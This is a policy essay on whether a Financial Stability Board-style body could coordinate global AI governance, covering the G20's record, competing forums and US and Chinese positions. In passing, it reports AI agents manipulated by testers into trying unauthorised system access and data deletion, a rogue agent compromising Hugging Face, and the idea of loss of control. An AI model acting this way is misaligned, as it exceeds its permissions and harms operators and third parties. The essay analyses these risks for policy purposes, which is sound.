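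Even a crude common measure can be useful. The first Basel accord gave nearly all loans to companies the same weight, whether the borrower was sound or close to bankruptcy, but it still set a minimum for banks' capital. AI regulators could likewise start by requiring the same tests under the same conditions. However, a crude AI test can miss a dangerous ability completely, whereas a crude capital rule usually misjudges the size of a known risk.

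### Keeping pace

Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about a hundredfold in the two years that regulators spent agreeing on the first Basel III standards, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Fully adopting those standards is taking nearly ten times as long as agreeing on them did. Even the FSB's annual routine is slow by comparison, because the G-SIB list published each November uses data from the end of the previous year. A list of AI developers with the same delay would be about three doublings out of date when it was published.

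As models improve, however, duties to report incidents, protect a model from theft and give outside testers access go out of date more slowly than numerical limits. Legislators can also make those limits easy to change. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than ten trillion trillion calculations, and the Commission can adjust that threshold without a new law.

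The FSB chose general rules in its own guidance on AI for financial firms. It opened a consultation on June 10, 2026, and published the final version on October 15. In the FSB announcement, the official in charge, Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of "an accelerated timeframe", but the four months from draft to final text were slightly longer than one doubling. General rules are also harder to enforce through peer review. Reviewers can easily see whether a country requires its banks to hold 10% capital, but they will argue about whether human oversight of an AI system is "proportionate", the word in the guidance.

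### A list of "systemically important" AI developers

Suppose the G20 asked for a list of AI developers whose models could damage the world economy, drawn up in the same way as the list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). Some of the necessary steps have a partial counterpart for AI today, mostly in the EU, but four have none.

| Step for banks | Counterpart for AI developers |
|---|---|
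| Choose a worldwide sample | Partial: the EU's computing threshold, which applies to models rather than companies |
| Agree on indicators | None |
| Collect data under legal powers | Partial: the EU can demand information; elsewhere much depends on consent |
| Convert shares of world totals into scores | None |
| Sort by score into buckets | None |
| Publish the names | Partial: the AI Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk |
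| Impose extra requirements under national law | Partial: the EU and some US states place duties on the largest developers |
| Review one another's enforcement | None |

Effort alone would not fill the gaps. The G-SIB method averages a bank's shares of world totals. If one company's models handled 20% of the world's AI use, mostly office work, and a second company had only 0.5% but had just built the best model for breaking into banking software, the method would rank the first company far above the second. Ranking by size makes sense for banks because a bank does the most damage when it fails, and a bigger bank's failure does more damage. But an AI model can do damage while working perfectly if a criminal is using it.

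Including test results for dangerous abilities in the list would avoid this mistake, but the capital surcharge would still have no obvious equivalent in AI. Capital absorbs a bank's losses after they happen, whichever loans went bad. Stronger security or more outside testing makes particular accidents less likely, and no one has worked out how much of either a given score should require. The method does not transfer easily even within finance, as the FSB's abandoned list of insurers showed.

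### What the FSB can do about AI

The FSB's work on AI shows what its methods can and cannot do. Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it can find and exploit weaknesses in systems such as those of banks (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). FSB members discussed the model in Washington that same month. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's main risk committee, promised that the FSB would pass on whatever information was available, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Officials outside the United States worried that having little access to the model put their banks at a disadvantage. Within the month, the FSB had started to gather what its members knew. That speed is a strength of a standing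 network, but the FSB could not get its members the model.

The FSB's guidance for financial firms consists of 12 "sound practices", four on governance across the firm and eight on managing AI systems from selection to daily use. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the guidance in which testers at a life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The FSB (2026) calls the practices a "menu" that firms "could apply", and in June it added that it had not designed them for the new risks from frontier models. One practice tells firms to manage their dependence on outside AI providers. A bank can use several providers or prepare a backup, but if only a few companies offer comparable models, the bank has little power to change how they build them.

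In his August 2026 letter to the G20, Bailey wrote that financial firms should fix software flaws faster, rehearse their recovery from attacks, and be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning from empty machines (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026). National supervisors can order firms to take each of these steps and inspect the results.

Bailey could only appeal to governments about the developers of the models. He wrote that support for "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" should be a priority. He also wrote that many jurisdictions have no protocols for developing and releasing frontier models, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. The FSB promised to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". AI will stay on its agenda in 2027, according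 to Basar (2026) in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

Financial authorities have one indirect way to oversee technology companies. Since 2025, EU law has let them oversee suppliers on which many financial firms depend, and the first group they chose included Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. They could add an AI developer to that group if enough banks came to rely on its models. They could then examine the service it sells to banks, but not its decision to release a model to everyone else. If a new model could break into payment systems, the authorities could order banks to patch their software within days but could not make the developer delay the release until the banks had finished.

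## Whether governments would create and sustain such a body

Governments could close many of the institutional gaps in AI governance if they wanted to. In finance, they acted under unusual political conditions. Bank failures were spreading from country to country, a crash had discredited the existing arrangements, and the leading members of the G20 wanted a stronger body.

### Which AI harms cross borders

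Financial regulators cooperate largely out of self-interest. John Schindler, the FSB's secretary general, explains why in a July 2026 speech, *Multilateralism, Utopia, and the Financial Stability Board* (FSB, 2026). Risky business moves to wherever the rules are weakest, so a country that tightens its rules alone may drive an activity abroad and still suffer when it goes wrong. Schindler says a country might think it can go its own way if it is closed to foreign capital or if its financial sector outside banking is too small to matter, but most FSB members fit neither description.

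Cyberattacks that use AI fit this pattern well. Banks and hospitals in many countries run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it in all of them. Bailey told the G20 in August 2026 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", as Roland (2026) reports in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*. But governments also break into foreign computers. A model that finds flaws before anyone else does gives a country's intelligence services an advantage, which they would lose by sharing every discovery.

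Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, could also cross borders. In a limited incident in 2026, a rogue OpenAI agent triggered a hack that compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). No state gains from a system that nobody controls, so governments should find this the easiest subject to agree on. But a government that thinks the danger is remote may still prefer to develop AI quickly.

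The harm from ordinary AI accidents mostly stays local. When hiring software discriminates or a hospital's diagnostic system fails, the victims usually live where the system is in use, and their own regulators can act. But a fault in a model that firms in many countries rely on can cause harm across borders.

Competition between countries may also weaken AI rules more than banking rules. A government that raises its banks' capital requirements alone still benefits, because its taxpayers are less likely to have to rescue a bank, but a government that restricts an AI model alone may gain little. Suppose country A makes a developer hold back a model with strong hacking abilities for 90 days so that banks can fix their software. After 30 days, a developer in country B releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. A's banks have had 30 days to prepare instead of 90, and B's developer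 has the market to itself for the other 60. A would gain more from coordination than it does in banking, but B has less reason to agree to it.

The United States and China are in roughly this position. Chinese developers publish increasingly capable models for anyone to download. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this has made the US administration more eager to keep other countries within the American "tech ecosystem".

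Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal for a Geotechnology Stability Board depends on keeping technical cooperation separate from geopolitical rivalry. Eurasia Group claims that financial bodies stand above geopolitics. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* supports this claim and argues that the United States, China and Europe work together in the FSB despite their conflicts, because global finance is too important to break.

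Schindler's speech supports only part of this. He reports that members remain engaged and that 29 jurisdictions have volunteered to draw up action plans for better cross-border payments. He heads the FSB's staff, so he has an interest in saying this, but the jurisdictions did volunteer. He also says that governments' political priorities shape the FSB's consensus through their finance ministries, and that this consensus may have shifted faster in recent years. His list of current priorities omits climate risk. The FSB published a roadmap on climate risk in 2021 but paused further policy work on the subject in 2025, as the US administration turned against it. The Bank for International Settlements, which houses the FSB, suspended Russia's central bank in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

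Financial cooperation seems to survive political conflict partly by dropping proposals that powerful members won't accept. An AI body that did the same might keep working on incident reports and testing methods but avoid limits on frontier models, where American and Chinese interests clash most.

### Whether AI has had its 2008

G20 leaders replaced the Financial Stability Forum with the FSB less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025), which drew on a survey that 20 of the 21 members answered, reports that members think the group works best in a crisis. Eighty percent of members rated the G20 as effective on global financial and economic challenges since 2008. Members also agreed that its effectiveness had declined, and most blamed geopolitical tension, an overloaded agenda and poor continuity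 from year to year.

AI has not had a comparable shock. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed financial authorities, and the Hugging Face hack raised doubts about how closely AI companies watch their own tests. Neither caused losses that forced heads of government to act together.

The first large shock might come from the stock market. According to the FSB, Bailey warned in his August 2026 letter that heavy borrowing by investors, high share prices and optimism about AI could amplify a market fall. Such a crash would bring finance ministers together, but they would probably respond with rules on borrowing, which the FSB already works on, and not regulate the AI models themselves.

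Even a disaster doesn't always lead governments to create a new board. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a G20 expert panel's report, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age*, proposed a Global Health Threats Board modeled partly on the FSB. The G20 instead created a joint task force of finance and health officials, and later helped launch the Pandemic Fund, which pays for countries' preparations. An AI disaster could be even more divisive. Governments rarely treat a foreign bank's failure as a hostile act, but they might well suspect an attack if a rival's model shut down their power grid.

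The case for acting before a crisis is that an existing group can respond faster. The Financial Stability Forum did not prevent the crash, but in April 2008 it published detailed recommendations that the G20 leaders could build on that November. The voluntary Coordinating Forum that Jelinek and colleagues suggest as a first step could likewise prepare a common format for reporting AI incidents and decide whom to contact in each government.

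The committee could also easily become idle. Schindler complains that members of bodies like his tend to "delegate down to the lowest level that will be accepted". If that happens even at the FSB, whose work affects every large bank, an AI committee that makes no decisions would struggle to attract senior officials. Its value would depend on whether staff did specific work between meetings.

### The G20's record on AI

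Five years after the G20 adopted its AI principles, ministers meeting in Maceió, Brazil, included AI for "inclusive sustainable development" in a declaration (G20, 2024). South Africa went further in 2025 by setting up a task force on AI, but its work ended in a chair's statement, which doesn't need every member's approval. The statement affirms that jurisdictions are entitled to regulate AI themselves and acknowledges a voluntary initiative to give African countries better access to computing power, training and data. It doesn't create a body to follow up on either point.

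The leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November went worse. The United States boycotted it and Argentina refused to endorse the declaration (Ventura, 2026, *G20 Leaders Are Headed to Miami*). The United States then took over the presidency and cut the agenda to three priorities, including leadership in AI and other emerging technologies.

Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new organizations to regulate AI. US officials also warned against an "FDA for AI", according to IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026). The FDA is the US agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them.

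The ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). The principles call on governments to apply existing sector rules, limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot handle, and consider what is lost by delaying a technology. They also ask members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies, while allowing for international discussions. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that the principles also urge countries not to create new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text has no such clause. Other members may have resisted the clause, or the United States may have settled for the language on sovereignty.

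The US objection to new regulators doesn't strictly apply to the proposed committee, which would not regulate anyone, and the principles favor voluntary cooperation and sharing best practice. But a presidency that wants each country to make its own policy is unlikely to sponsor a permanent body whose job is to point out where those policies conflict.

President Trump's statements in November 2026 leave slightly more room for such a body. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that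 the administration is also divided on AI. Its position could therefore change.

China wants more international governance of AI, but not mainly through the G20. At Chapel Hill its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for a global system based on broad consensus and said the UN should be the main channel for developing standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". Turobov's favorable reading of the G20's record, that cooperation on AI survives changes of presidency, still has some support. China and the United States both accepted the Chapel Hill text, and the G20 (2026) ministers' joint statement acknowledged the 2019 AI principles. But the cooperation that has survived is agreement on texts that leave every member free to do as it likes.

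G20 leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles at their summit near Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* lists Chinese objections and the US dispute with South Africa among the barriers to results there. The announced priorities do not include a standing committee.

Later presidencies look more promising. Britain holds the presidency in 2027 and South Korea in 2028. Both have hosted international summits on AI safety and run their own AI safety institutes. Either could put the committee on the agenda, but the G20 decides by consensus, so the United States could still block it.

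### A charter outside the G20

A sympathetic presidency would also have to deal with members' wish to keep the G20 informal. They reaffirmed this in the South African G20 Presidency's review, which defines informality as having no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. Most members also wanted to merge, pause or drop some of the G20's more than 20 working groups, and the review recommends placing any temporary task force under an existing one. A permanent committee with a charter and five units would conflict with each of these positions.

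The FSB has a charter and a secretariat, yet G20 members count its creation among their achievements. They can accept it because it is outside the G20, has its own membership and is hosted in Basel. The G20 has also relied on outside organizations to host other work. The OECD hosts the Inclusive Framework, through which more than 140 countries and territories work against tax avoidance by multinational companies. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization hosts a system that the G20 launched in 2011 to share data on crops and food markets.

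An AI body could follow the same route, but officials would have to run it, rather than the heads of government Jelinek and colleagues want. It would also need a host that both the United States and China accept. The OECD is at least conceivable, because China takes part in its tax framework although it is not a member.

### The other forums

Several other bodies have taken up parts of the committee's role. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

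| Body | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assesses evidence; does not prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discussion only |
| Paris Call | France, Canada and four other countries; OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies | Signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents; no deadlines or common risk limits |
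| China's proposed organization | States that choose to join | Would coordinate development and rules; no proposed power to enforce them |

None of these bodies has the FSB's combination of agreed standards, a commitment to apply them and published peer reviews. The Paris Call comes closest to specific commitments and includes companies that build frontier models, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The UN bodies have the widest reach, but the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel's members in February 2026, when 117 countries voted in favor.

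On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would go well beyond what Jelinek and colleagues propose. Guterres's deadline would be ambitious even after a crisis, and he cannot hold governments to it.

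The growing number of forums makes the need for coordination more obvious, but it also gives any government that dislikes the G20 committee the easy excuse that another forum already does the job.

### Countries without a seat

Critics object that the G20 leaves out most countries. Only 19 of the UN's 193 member states have their own seats, though the European Union and the African Union represent many of the others collectively. Countries that build no frontier models would still suffer from cyberattacks and job losses, so they have good reason to want a say.

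Jelinek and colleagues address the concern about countries outside the G20 with the committee's consultation secretariat. The FSB's regional groups do something similar, and according to the FSB, the governor of Saudi Arabia's central bank now advises on how those groups could contribute more. Consultation can bring overlooked problems to the committee's attention, but it doesn't give those consulted a vote. The tax framework offers a stronger answer because countries outside the G20 take part in its decisions as equals, though this makes the negotiation much larger.

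In 2026 the United States did not invite South Africa, a G20 member, to the Miami summit and treated Poland as a full member, as Ventura describes. According to Bociurkiw (2026), in *The World Order Is Running on Empty*, no member had been shut out of a leaders' summit before, and the African Union will be Africa's only representative in Miami. A host can do this partly because the G20 has no charter that guarantees its members a seat. That gives smaller members a practical reason to want the committee to have such a charter.
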